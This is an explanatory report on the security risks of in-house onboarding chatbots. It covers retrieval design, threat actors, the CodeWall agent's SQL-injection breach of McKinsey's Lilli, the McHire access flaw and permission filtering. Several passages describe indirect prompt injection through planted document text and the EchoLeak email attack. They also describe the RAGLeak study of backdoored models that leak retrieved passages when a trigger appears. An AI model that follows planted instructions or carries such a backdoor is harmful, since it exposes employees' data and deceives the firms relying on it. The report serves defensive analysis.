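# Security risks of an in-house AI chatbot for employee onboarding

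## How an onboarding chatbot is built and who might attack it

An onboarding chatbot answers a new employee's questions in everyday language, using the employer's own documents. It is usually part of a wider help service for staff. *FACTS About Building Retrieval Augmented Generation-based Chatbots* (Akkiraju, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that the chip maker NVIDIA built for IT help and HR benefits, and Microsoft's *The case for AI in employee assistance* describes an assistant that the company gave its whole staff for HR, IT and building services. Each relies on a language model, a program that writes text by predicting the next piece from all the text it has received. The model alone has no information about a particular firm's pay dates, so builders add a login, a search over company documents, standing instructions, a log and sometimes functions that let it take actions.

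A hypothetical firm of 2,000 people has a chatbot that searches a staff handbook, a set of IT guides and a folder of HR forms. The chatbot can also open help desk tickets, but it has no connection to the payroll system. On her first morning, a new hire asks it, "How do I set up my payroll account?"

### One question, from login to log

She has to sign in before she can ask anything. With Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely sold workplace assistant, the customer's existing sign-in rules apply, including a second proof of identity where the customer requires one. Microsoft states that the assistant reaches only data the signed-in user may already open. The login keeps strangers out, and every later step that depends on who is asking also relies on it.

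The chatbot next searches for passages relevant to the question, a step called retrieval. Engineers call the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* (Booth, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes the retrieval step in detail for a chatbot that the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, built to search its own guidance. In that system, software first cuts every document into passages and converts each passage into a list of 768 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The indexed passages form the knowledge base. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and picks the three passages whose lists are closest to the question's. For the new hire, these might be the handbook page on pay dates, the IT guide to the payroll portal and the HR form for bank details.

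The chatbot has to apply access rules, the records of who may read which document, during this search. Once a passage the user may not see reaches the model, the firm depends on the model not to repeat it. NVIDIA's team chose its search product because it respected the permissions already attached to company files. *AI Engineering Blueprint for On-Premises Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Weeger, Winkler et al., 2026) describes a design that also filters during retrieval, so that the passages contain only what the user may see.

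The application then adds the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a test of whether models keep to an assigned job, includes a sample prompt for an HR onboarding bot. The prompt allows the bot to explain forms and deadlines but forbids it to handle Social Security numbers or bank details, which the employee must enter in the official systems. A good answer to the payroll question therefore directs the employee to the portal. Akkiraju and colleagues first wrote many of their safety rules into prompts, but found that not all models followed them consistently, so they moved the rules into separate software that checks the question before the model answers and the answer afterwards.

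The model now receives the system prompt, the passages and the question as one run of text. An official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, said that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being a short piece of text. Nothing in the model's design separates instructions from reference material. In NIST's version, the model receives the passages one at a time. It drafts an answer from the first and may revise it after each of the others, so a bad third passage can spoil a good draft.

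Some assistants can also use tools, which are functions that the model requests and ordinary software carries out. The example firm's only tool opens a ticket, which would help if the new hire's portal login failed. Workday, which sells HR and payroll software, offers an agent that can update an employee's payment elections, the settings that decide where the salary goes. Workday also documents a narrower tool that can look up only the signed-in user's personal details and cannot change any data. Depending on the tools an employer provides, an assistant could therefore respond to the same payroll question by giving directions or by changing the employee's bank account.

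Before showing an answer, NIST's chatbot uses the model again to check whether the passages support it, and withholds it if they do not. Answers that pass include a page reference. NIST relies on the same kind of filter against manipulation, which is a weak point because text that misleads the model once may mislead it again.

Last, the system logs conversations. NVIDIA routes traffic to its models through a gateway that logs inputs and outputs, and access to the log is restricted. Microsoft 365 Copilot stores each exchange in the user's chat history. NIST was still considering fuller logging of security events when it published its account. A log lets investigators reconstruct an attack, but it also keeps whatever people typed, and new employees may well type a bank account number despite instructions not to. In *Cybersecurity Considerations When Implementing HR Chatbots*, Amos warns of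 staff who browse conversation logs they have no reason to read. He gives no figures, but the remedy he proposes, need-to-know permissions that are reviewed regularly, takes little to put in place.

### What "in-house" covers

"In-house" means that the assistant serves the firm's own staff. It does not settle who runs the software, and the arrangements form a range.

At one end, the firm buys a finished assistant, such as Microsoft's Employee Self-Service agent. The supplier provides the model and the interface, and the customer adds the knowledge sources, instructions, actions and connections to systems such as Workday. In the middle, the firm writes its own application and sends the assembled text to a supplier's model. Akkiraju and colleagues recommend a company gateway for this arrangement, to record all such traffic in one place. The example firm works this way.

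A firm can also run the model on its own machines. NIST did so because commercial providers may store conversations and because of their expense. It first tried the largest version of Meta's openly available Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That was too slow on a single workstation with four graphics processors, so NIST used the 70-billion-parameter version. Weeger and colleagues also cite data protection law as a reason to run the model in-house. Their blueprint includes the login, access control, filters and monitoring that simpler open-source packages often lack. It is a first version and has not yet been evaluated with industry partners.

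Moving along this range reduces the number of outside companies that hold the firm's text, but the firm must secure more software itself. It does not protect against tampered documents, because a doctored handbook page reaches a model in the firm's server room as easily as one in a supplier's data centre.

### What an attacker could damage

Security engineers usually sort harm into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies this scheme to this kind of system. Attacks on confidentiality extract protected knowledge, attacks on integrity make the system retrieve or produce content the attacker chose, and attacks on availability make it fail on legitimate questions. Any of these attacks can lead to an unsafe action through the chatbot's tools as well as a bad answer, so the tools also need protection.

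For the example firm, confidentiality covers any salary list or disciplinary letter misplaced in the HR folder. Integrity covers the payroll directions that the new hire receives. The chatbot's actions are limited to tickets for now. Answers can also be wrong without an attacker. Microsoft warns people building its agent that, without clearer instructions, an employee who asks for their own company code may get a manager's code instead. Such ordinary mistakes make manipulated answers harder to detect.

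### Who might attack, and from where

| Attacker | Starts with | Can reach in the example firm |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no account | An internet connection | The login page, plus any server or interface that the firm has left open by mistake |
| Outsider who can only send or publish text | An email address, a website or a document that someone will pass on | Whatever the firm copies into the knowledge base, and through it the model |
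| Curious or dishonest employee | A valid login | Everything that retrieval returns for that login, the ticket tool, and any source document the employee may edit |
| Holder of a stolen account | A colleague's login | All that the colleague can reach, including past chats |
| Supplier, or someone inside one | Control of the model or other software | The questions and passages sent to it, and the behaviour of the model itself |

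*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) similarly classifies attackers by their access to the model's components, the documents and the training data. In one of its examples, an attacker queries a medical assistant to learn whether a particular diagnosis appears in the index, which may be enough to expose a named patient. If an onboarding chatbot searches an HR folder, an employee could likewise ask about a colleague and a grievance procedure. The chatbot could leak information by revealing whether it found a match, even if it quotes nothing.

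Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, distinguish insiders and outsiders who can question the assistant from attackers who never question it and only need to place text where it will read it. Attackers who only place text are easy to overlook because no login record will show them.

Model suppliers get less attention as a threat than they deserve. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) distinguishes an outsider who puts a tampered copy of a popular model on a look-alike download site, a rogue engineer at an honest developer, and a malicious developer that ships an agent which covertly sends user data back to it. NIST downloads its models directly from the producer, which protects against the look-alike site but not the other two threats.

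### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Anyone who can get text into the model's input can try to steer it. In a direct prompt injection, the user types text that makes the model depart from the operator's instructions. In a harmless example, a new hire tells the chatbot to forget its formal tone and explain the payroll portal as a pirate would, and it does, although the system prompt calls for neutral language.

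In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email, document or web page that the model later receives and follows. For example, an IT employee could add a line of white text to the printer guide telling any AI assistant to end its answers by recommending the canteen's soup. Someone who later asked the chatbot an ordinary question about printers would also get the recommendation and could not see why. An attacker can use the same method to steal data through an assistant with more access, as in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an innocent-looking email.

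*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) identifies two boundaries in every system of this kind that make the route possible. At the first, documents from outside, possibly from an attacker, enter storage and stay there. At the second, retrieval copies passages from storage into the text that the model receives. In the paper's catalogue, built from 43 publications, 12 of 38 attacks enter where the system takes in documents. This figure reflects what researchers choose to study (31 of the publications concern attacks and nine concern defences), so it is weak evidence of how often firms suffer such attacks.

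The NCSC's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. This is why the chatbot's tools matter so much. A line planted as a joke does little harm if the chatbot can only open tickets.

### Why onboarding differs from other uses

New employees lack the background to tell an odd answer from a normal one. Booth and colleagues call the risk from wrong answers minimal for their internal audience, but they base this on the assumption that NIST researchers will notice problems and can check the cited page. New employees also have reason to trust the chatbot, since Microsoft found that staff who double-check a general AI chat tool expect a company-endorsed assistant to be right. Microsoft's agent can put an "official source" badge on its answers,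 and the badge would presumably also appear on an answer drawn from an official document that somebody had altered.

One document can strongly affect a chatbot's answers. When Microsoft expected a rush of questions about its return-to-office policy, it gave the agent a single page compiled from verified HR material, and by its own count user satisfaction on that subject rose from 85 to 98 per cent. An attacker who could edit such a page would have as much influence over the answers.

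New employees also submit details that thieves want. Texas A&M University-San Antonio's *Payment Election Enrollment Event (ESS)*, a guide for new staff, includes an onboarding step where they enter their bank's name, its routing number and their account number. An attacker could get these details from the example firm's recruits without breaking into payroll, by altering an IT guide so that it directs them to a false portal. The chatbot would then give recruits the portal's address in the firm's own name.

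The third peculiarity, that most of what a new hire needs is not secret, helps the defender. NVIDIA's help bot for IT and benefits covers about 2,000 documents, whereas its company-wide bot covers about 500 million. A firm that keeps its onboarding collection small can have a person read every page, so that little in it is left to leak. The integrity of those pages is then a larger worry than their confidentiality.

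Specialists disagree about where the main danger lies. Some see it in ordinary software flaws, like those behind the breach of Lilli, McKinsey's in-house assistant. Others point to excessive access, since a chatbot quickly finds information that too many employees could already open. A third group thinks nobody can reliably stop planted instructions, so firms must limit what a manipulated assistant can do. A fourth expects training and filtering to make successful attacks rare enough to tolerate. Still others warn that staff without an approved assistant will paste company data into unapproved ones.

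## The view that ordinary software flaws are the main danger

Most of an onboarding chatbot, from the login page to the database, is ordinary web software. People who hold this view expect attackers to come in through that software, as they do with other business applications. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, argues that much of what people call AI security "is still software security, data security, and configuration governance". He co-founded Promptfoo, which sells testing for AI applications, so he has no commercial reason to play down risks from the model.

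One argument for this view is that ordinary software flaws can expose more data. Someone who talks a chatbot into misbehaving can usually get only the data available to that conversation, while a flaw in the surrounding software may expose every employee's conversations at once. Software flaws also have well-understood fixes. A programmer can permanently fix a flawed database query, but specialists still disagree about whether anyone can stop a model from following instructions planted in the text it reads.

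### How CodeWall got into Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey launched its chatbot, Lilli, in 2023 for a staff that now numbers about 43,000. Lilli has much the same parts as the example firm's chatbot but is far larger, searching more than 100,000 internal documents and handling over 500,000 prompts a month. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, used an AI agent to attack it. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with only a domain name and had no login or inside knowledge.

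The agent first found technical documentation that McKinsey had left on the open internet. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where Lilli's software accepts requests from other programs. Of these, 22 did not require a login, and one of those wrote users' searches into the database.

A request of this kind carries pairs of field names and values, for instance a field called "department" with the value "payroll". The receiving program turns them into a command in SQL, the language that most business databases use. If the program pastes a user's text into the command, the database cannot distinguish the programmer's part from the user's, so a user can add commands of their own. This type of flaw is called SQL injection. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out that programmers have known about it since the 1990s.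 The standard defence sends the values to the database separately from the command, so that the database treats them only as data. Lilli's programmers had done this for the values but had pasted the field names straight into the command.

The database's error messages contained the agent's own field names, a sign that its text was reaching the command. The agent then made fifteen attempts, learning more about the command from each error, until the database returned live company data. CodeWall says the whole process, up to full read and write access, took two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the model usage cost about $20.

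Price also said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, and that a widely used free scanner missed it too. This is plausible because most security tests vary the values in a request and leave the field names alone, as Kiledjian (2026) explains in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*.

| What CodeWall says it could reach | CodeWall's count |
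|---|---|
| Chat messages, stored as readable text | 46.5 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| AI assistants | 384,000 |
| Workspaces | 94,000 |
| Indexed passages from the knowledge base | 3.68 million |
| System prompts and model configurations | 95 |

CodeWall adds that the agent read individual employees' search histories by combining the injection with a second flaw, a missing check on who may open each record.

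### How much of the account holds up

In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (11 March 2026), McKinsey confirmed the flaw and wrote that it had fixed the problem within hours. It added that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no sign that the researcher or anyone else without permission had accessed clients' data or confidential information. CodeWall's timeline fits the claim of a quick repair. CodeWall wrote to McKinsey's security team on 1 March, and the next day McKinsey closed all the endpoints that lacked a login, took its development environment offline and blocked the public documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March.

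The two companies' accounts could both be accurate, because they partly cover different things. Kiledjian distinguishes between what an attacker could reach, what they opened and what they took, and notes that CodeWall's post conflates them. CodeWall published no screenshots or samples, so its figures might be records that the agent retrieved or only row counts from the database. McKinsey's statement covers only client information, not staff messages, accounts or prompts.

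Whether the files were exposed is more sharply disputed. CodeWall wrote that the database gave a direct download address for them, but *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, in the Financial Times, cites a person close to McKinsey as saying that they sat in separate storage and were "never at risk". Nothing published settles this. If the person is right, the 728,000 is a count of file names, which can still be revealing when they include a client or a takeover target.

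CodeWall had a strong commercial incentive to tell a dramatic story. Its post ends with an invitation to book a sales call, and Price told the Financial Times that he was the company's only employee. But he also told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date, which, if true, makes major fabrication unlikely. There is strong evidence that the flaw existed and gave access to a live database. The totals are CodeWall's own unaudited figures, and no public evidence shows that a criminal used the same route.

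### Why writable system prompts matter

CodeWall says that Lilli kept its system prompts in the database that the agent could write to. Its post lists 95 configurations across 12 model types, which Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes as 95 writable system prompts. One database command could have changed the operator's standing instructions for everyone who used them. CodeWall does not claim to have changed any.

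An attacker who can change the system prompt needs no prompt injection, because the model is built to follow the instructions there. In the example firm, the attacker could replace the payroll portal's address in the system prompt with that of a fake portal, and every new hire who asked about payroll would be given the false address. A doctored IT guide does the same damage only when retrieval selects it. A filter on users' questions would catch neither attack, because the questions are innocent.

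According to CodeWall, an attacker with the same access could also remove the assistant's rules on what to refuse, skew its advice, or have it put confidential details into answers that staff later paste into documents for outsiders. CodeWall also asserts that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, since a firm that records database changes or keeps versions of its configuration could notice. The firm would need to have set this up beforehand. According to DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026), which relies on CodeWall here, Lilli's prompts had no access restrictions beyond the login that the agent had already bypassed.

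Commentators disagree about whether this counts as an ordinary software failure. D'Angelo argues that the way in was familiar and the AI only increased the damage. Wharton treats the writable prompts as an attack on the integrity of company decisions, of a kind that traditional security practice does not fully cover. D'Angelo is more convincing on prevention, because protecting a prompt takes the same measures as protecting any other critical setting. Wharton has a point about what follows a breach. A firm that finds an intruder in its assistant's database has to ask whether any answers changed and whether staff who acted on them need to be told, questions that a conventional breach report would not cover.

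### McHire and the unguarded record number

McHire, the Paradox.ai hiring chatbot platform that most McDonald's franchisees use, failed in an even simpler way in 2025. Applicants give its bot, Olivia, their contact details and preferred shifts, and new employees give an onboarding chatbot much the same information.

*Would you like an IDOR with that?* recounts how two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, applied for a job and tried to manipulate the chatbot Olivia with a prompt injection. The attempt failed, apparently because the bot was restricted to preset replies. They then went to the login page for restaurant owners, found a small link for Paradox.ai's own staff, and entered 123456 as both user name and password. This gave them administrator access to a test restaurant whose only employees were Paradox.ai staff.

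The account held nothing valuable, but when the researchers looked at their own test application, they saw that the software fetched it by a number, about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, they received a real applicant's contact details and a token that would have let them log in as that applicant. The server had checked that they were logged in but not that they were allowed to see the record. Engineers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR) or broken object-level authorization.

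Carroll and Curry say that anyone with a McHire account could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox.ai said in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that the researchers had downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. It said that most of the stored chat records had no link to a candidate and held no personal details, that its records showed no other intruder, and that Social Security numbers had remained protected. The researchers reported the problem at 5:46 pm on 30 June 2025, and the password had stopped working by 7:31 pm. Paradox.ai confirmed the following evening that the problem was completely fixed.

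Nobody had used the test account since 2019. Paradox.ai's penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, had never found the record flaw. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the company passed audits against two security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, in early 2019. Paradox.ai told Krebs that it did not hold its contractors to its internal standards at the time, but now does.

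Wharton describes a third exposure, at Sears Home Services in early 2026. A researcher found three databases without passwords, containing 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from customers' dealings with the company's AI agents.

The strongest evidence for this view is that nobody in these cases got in by tricking a model. However, the cases show what can go wrong more than how often it does. Specialists in web flaws found them by looking for such flaws, and the large totals count records that were exposed, not stolen. Criminals are nonetheless interested in this software. Antipov (2026), in *Исследователи заглянули в тёмную сторону ИИ и увидели рабочий криминальный конвейер*, reports in the Russian security press that attackers now study how popular AI platforms work internally and extract access keys from running programs.

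### Tampered parts from outside suppliers

A firm that writes its own code carefully can still install a flawed component made by someone else. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a tampered language model could give away. In its scenario, the attacker trains a model and offers it for download, or sells a training service to companies that want a customised one. The victim connects the model to its own search system and documents, which the attacker never touches. The model behaves normally until a question contains a trigger the attacker chose. It then returns the retrieved passages in scrambled form, and the attacker unscrambles them elsewhere.

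The researchers did this with three small open models, each of about three billion parameters, and three collections of text. They counted an attack as successful when the recovered text overlapped the original passages by more than half on a standard measure. Attacks succeeded in 91 to 100 per cent of cases on medical conversations, 58 to 73 per cent on company emails and 86 to 88 per cent on program code. Untampered models never passed the threshold on the emails, which are the closest match to an onboarding chatbot's data. They passed it in 40 to 44 per cent of cases on code, because code that does similar jobs looks similar. In one example, a user asked for the dates of a golf tournament, and the scrambled answer included most of the several people's addresses and phone numbers in the email that the search found.

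Ordinary checks did little against this attack. The tampered models answered normal questions almost as well as clean ones, with quality scores that differed by no more than 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Three detection methods lowered the attack's success rate by at most ten percentage points, since a filter that looks for copied passages does not detect scrambled ones. Further training on clean data did not remove the behaviour either.

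One defence, in which a second model checked whether the answer fitted the question, worked much better. It caught between 94 and 100 per cent of the scrambled replies and added about a second of waiting. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many honest answers it would have blocked, or test it against an attacker who had designed the model to get past it.

For an in-house chatbot, the danger also depends on who can ask questions. The attacker has to put the mark into a question, so an outsider would need a stolen login or a colluding employee. The model can leak only the passages it receives. If the search returns only documents that the logged-in user may open, a tampered model reveals little that the user could not already read. This follows from the design of the attack, but Chen and colleagues did not test systems with such access controls, which they list as a limitation of their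 study.

Many firms, including NVIDIA, send their model traffic through a gateway, which is another program that can fail. Antipov (2026), in *Худший кошмар параноика стал реальностью*, reports a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, that let an attacker replace a model's answers with their own choice of code. Hosted services are also a risk. The newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, summarises an experiment by the security company Dragos, which sent about two million prompts to popular AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a traceable web address or login key. Outsiders opened some of the addresses and used some of the keys, and Dragos reported signs of compromised providers and of resellers reading customers' prompts. The summary does not say how many of the addresses and keys were used or which services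 they leaked through, so a buyer cannot use it to decide which services to avoid.

### What each control would have stopped

A login on every endpoint would have kept CodeWall's agent away from the faulty search function. The safest arrangement is for the server to reject any request without a valid login unless a named person has approved an exception. This reduces the number of possible attackers but does not fix the flaw behind the login, which any McKinsey employee, or a thief with an employee's password, could still have used. McHire's login failed because the forgotten test account kept its old password, although Paradox.ai told Krebs that it had required a central login with a second proof of identity since 2020. A firm therefore needs a list of every account, including those that suppliers and testers created, and someone to delete the unused ones.

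Safe query construction would have stopped the Lilli attack at the database, whether the attacker was an outsider or an insider. Sending values separately from the query is not enough. D'Angelo, citing guidance from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, notes that this does not protect the names of tables and columns. The program has to compare each incoming field name with a fixed list and reject any name that is not on it. Testers should vary the names as well as the values. Even with the flaw in place, the attack would have done less harm if the search function had used a database account that could only add rows to the search history. The agent could not then have read anyone's messages or changed a prompt.

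Prompts should be stored separately from the database that holds conversations. A firm can keep them in a version-controlled archive where a second person approves each change, and let the chatbot read them but not alter them. Software can compare the prompt in use with the approved copy and alert staff when they differ, and staff can then restore the earlier text from the archive. Wharton recommends much the same measures, and D'Angelo would extend them to retrieval settings and the records of who may read what. At McKinsey, they would have prevented a silent rewrite of Lilli's instructions, though not the reading of 46.5 million messages. They are cheap for the example firm, which has one chatbot and a prompt that seldom changes.

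A permission check on every record would have limited Carroll and Curry to their own test application. On every request, the server should use the person's login, never the number in the request, to decide which records they may see. The same check would have blocked the route CodeWall's agent used to reach individual search histories, but it would not have stopped the agent from reading the tables directly through the injection. The check matters more once a chatbot has tools. If an onboarding assistant can look up payroll details, the lookup function has to enforce the limit itself, because the model may pass along whatever employee number a user types.

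Vetting suppliers and components gives less protection than the term suggests. Communications of the ACM reported that McDonald's said after the McHire exposure that it was committed to holding outside suppliers to high data protection standards, and Paradox.ai had its two audit certificates. More specific questions would have helped: which accounts exist, when someone last used each one, and whether testers have tried to open other people's records. Krebs found another reason to ask them, which was that malicious software on a Paradox.ai developer's personal device had stolen his saved passwords in June 2025. One seven-digit password had at some point opened accounts for Aramark, Lockheed Martin, Lowe's and Pepsi. Paradox.ai said that few of the stolen passwords were still valid.

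A firm can check a downloaded model by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one the producer published. Like NIST's practice of downloading only from the producer, this guards against look-alike copies but not against a fault the producer built in. RAGLeak shows that a quality test before installation would probably miss such a fault too. Limiting what the search passes to the model and checking whether each answer fits its question offer more protection against built-in faults.

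### Assistants that fail without a flaw in the code

Even if all these controls worked, an assistant could still give away company text. As a comparison, Chen and colleagues asked untampered models, in plain words, to repeat the passages they had received. The request succeeded in 32 to 58 per cent of attempts on company emails, depending on the model, and in 3 to 10 per cent on medical conversations. These were small models, and a simple filter for copied text reduced the success rate to zero. Still, the models leaked text because they followed a user's instruction, as their makers train them to do, and not because of a missing login or a faulty query.

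EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, poses the same problem from outside the company, since the sender needed neither a password nor a database flaw. Programmers can fix SQL injection because a database can receive values separately from commands. A language model has no such separation, so the fix that would have protected Lilli has no equivalent for language models.

Overly broad permissions can expose data even when the software has no flaws. The check that McHire lacked compares a request with the access rules, so it cannot catch a mistake in those rules. If the example firm's HR folder is open to all 2,000 employees, the chatbot will follow the rules and fetch a salary list misplaced there for any of them who asks.

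## The view that excessive access to company data is the main danger

The misplaced salary list was a danger before the example firm had a chatbot, and it stayed private only because nobody had looked. People who think excessive access is the main danger expect most losses to happen this way, with the chatbot revealing information the firm had already failed to protect to someone who needs no skill and may mean no harm. They think the firm should correct its access permissions before it worries about sophisticated attacks.

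Microsoft's deployment guidance describes oversharing as one of the most common risks organisations face with Microsoft 365 Copilot, because Copilot shows people whatever they already have permission to open.

### How forgotten files become easy answers

Oversharing means leaving documents readable by far more employees than need them, and it is seldom deliberate. Microsoft lists several causes in SharePoint, its document-sharing system. A site may admit only HR while a folder inside it still has looser settings that somebody added for a project years ago. An employee in a hurry may pick the ready-made group "everyone except external users", which in the example firm means all 2,000 people. Sites and files may also lack sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" that other software can act on.

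Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a handbook from a software vendor, points out that users once had to know what to search for to find overshared files, whereas a Copilot user can ask about an ordinary work matter and receive content from an overshared site. Retrieval also makes these files easier to find because it matches meaning as well as words. A spreadsheet named "Copy of Q3 v2" might never appear in a keyword search for "salary", but a chatbot could retrieve it for a question about pay because its rows list grades and amounts.

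Nobody seems to have independently measured how much data firms overshare or how often an assistant exposes it. Microsoft's guidance gives no figures. *Position*, a paper by Microsoft researchers (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), cites a November 2024 news report that customers had found Copilot could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails. Microsoft (2025) also told its sales partners that accidental access to confidential data often forces IT departments to slow or pause a deployment. These are impressions, but they carry some weight because Microsoft has little to gain from telling customers that its assistant exposes their files. However, the same notice also promotes Microsoft's remedy, claiming that firms which control oversharing can sometimes give everyone Copilot within two to four weeks.

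### One question, with and without a filter

Suppose the new hire asks the example firm's chatbot, "What are the pay bands here?" The software scores how closely each indexed passage matches the question, with 1 as a perfect match. These are the eight best matches, with invented scores.

| Rank | Passage | Score | People who should be able to open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salary list, by name and grade | 0.88 | 12 (HR) |
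| 2 | Handbook: how pay bands work | 0.86 | 2,000 |
| 3 | Draft of next year's pay bands | 0.83 | 20 (HR and directors) |
| 4 | Form for requesting a grade review | 0.79 | 2,000 |
| 5 | Offer letter to a colleague | 0.76 | 13 (HR and the colleague) |
| 6 | Handbook: dates of the yearly pay review | 0.72 | 2,000 |
| 7 | Handbook: overtime rates | 0.69 | 2,000 |
| 8 | IT guide: how to read a payslip | 0.64 | 2,000 |

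Without a permission filter, the chatbot passes the model the five top-ranked passages, including three the new hire isn't allowed to see. The model might answer from the handbook alone, or it might include a colleague's salary.

If the software filters during the search, it discards the passages ranked 1, 3 and 5 before choosing five, so the model receives those ranked 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8. The model cannot reveal the salary list because it never receives it. If the software filters only after choosing the top five, the model receives two passages. This is equally safe, but the answers will be less complete, and staff may press the firm to loosen the filter.

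Now suppose the salary list has the HR folder's actual setting, which gives all 2,000 employees access. The filter works correctly, but the salary list returns to the top of the results. The filter cuts the number of confidential passages in this example from three to one, and only correcting the file's permissions cuts it to zero.

### Three ways to apply the access rules

To filter results by permission, the software needs to know who is asking and who may open each passage. The easiest design for getting a prototype running uses neither, which is why teams choose it. The new hire signs in to the chatbot, but the chatbot searches the document store through its own service account, which can read everything, so the store returns the best matches no matter who asked. An author writing for ISC2 (2026), an association of security professionals, calls this "collapsed identity" and the deepest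 design flaw they keep seeing. With assistants that act on a user's behalf, the store may identify neither the person nor the assistant, only an account that several programs share. This makes the chatbot a confused deputy, a program that can be led to use its own access for someone who lacks it. It also makes a leak harder to trace, because the store's log lists every request under the same name.

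A better design sends each question to the source system under the employee's own identity. Microsoft offers this for SharePoint as a "remote" source. SharePoint runs the search and applies its current access rules, so if HR locks the salary list at 9:00, the chatbot cannot find it at 9:01. The drawback is that every answer depends on the source system being available and searching well, and a firm with documents in five systems needs all five to work this way.

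Many firms instead copy the documents into one index along with their permissions. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes the procedure. When the software takes in a document, it stores the identifiers of the people and groups who may read it in extra index fields. When someone asks a question, the software checks those fields against that person's identity and groups. In Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service for applications, the chatbot attaches a token that identifies the signed-in user. The service then looks up the user's groups and returns only passages whose permissions list the user or one of those groups.

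The index's copy of the permissions goes out of date between refreshes. Microsoft says that the source's permissions govern search results "as soon as the permissions are synchronized in the index", so a change has no effect on search before then. Suppose the example firm refreshes its index every Sunday night. On Tuesday morning, HR finds that all employees can open the salary list and restricts it to 12 people. SharePoint blocks everyone else at once, but the chatbot can keep quoting the list to any employee for more than five days.

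Group membership can also be out of date. Azure AI Search looks up a user's groups when the user asks a question, but Amazon's equivalent service relies on data it collected earlier, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*. An employee who leaves the HR department would still see HR's documents through the chatbot until the next collection. A new employee may not yet belong to any group in the collected data, so the chatbot would presumably find little or nothing for them. An administrator may fix that by going back to the account that can read everything.

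A smaller risk comes from limits on file permissions. Microsoft warns that its search service supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file and may not enforce any beyond that. Each entry covers one person or one group, so a firm that shared its handbook with 2,000 employees by name would exceed the limit by 1,000, while sharing it with an "all staff" group would use only one entry.

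The example firm could avoid most of this by indexing only documents that every employee may read and giving the service account access to nothing else. The account would then have nothing restricted to leak, provided someone has checked that the HR folder contains only forms. Microsoft's 2026 procedure recommends a permission setting that limits the software to named SharePoint sites.

### Labels, and a fault that bypassed them

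Cleaning up years of loose permissions takes time, and Microsoft offers stopgaps. Administrators can restrict Copilot's search to a list of approved sites, run reports to find overshared data, or hide particular sites from Copilot. Syskit considers the approved list not worth the trouble and calls every measure except correct permissions a band-aid or a refinement. It is right that a hidden site stays open to anyone with the link. But a firm that must launch next month cannot review every folder in time, so hiding its HR site immediately is still useful.

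Firms can also use sensitivity labels to limit what Copilot processes. A data loss prevention (DLP) policy can keep it from processing anything labelled "Confidential", even for a user who is allowed to open the file. This protection failed in early 2026. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office365ITPros, 2026) quotes a service notice of 3 February in which Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot Chat pick up emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* also reported that Copilot had summarised messages it should have skipped. Customers first complained on 21 January, and Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February.

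Microsoft told Fox News that the fault affected emails the users had written themselves and gave nobody information they were not already authorised to see. The notice also appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England. According to a BBC report relayed by TahawulTech, the NHS said that the contents of the emails stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information was exposed. Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations the fault affected.

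If that account is right, the harm was small because the underlying permissions held. The failure still matters to firms that use labels to keep certain text away from AI altogether. Office365ITPros calls Sent Items an obvious folder to test, but admits it missed the fault on its own system until a reader mentioned it. It then ran a check that any firm could copy, sending an email labelled "Confidential" about an invented project and asking Copilot about the project. With the repair in place, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content, which still confirmed that a message on the subject existed.

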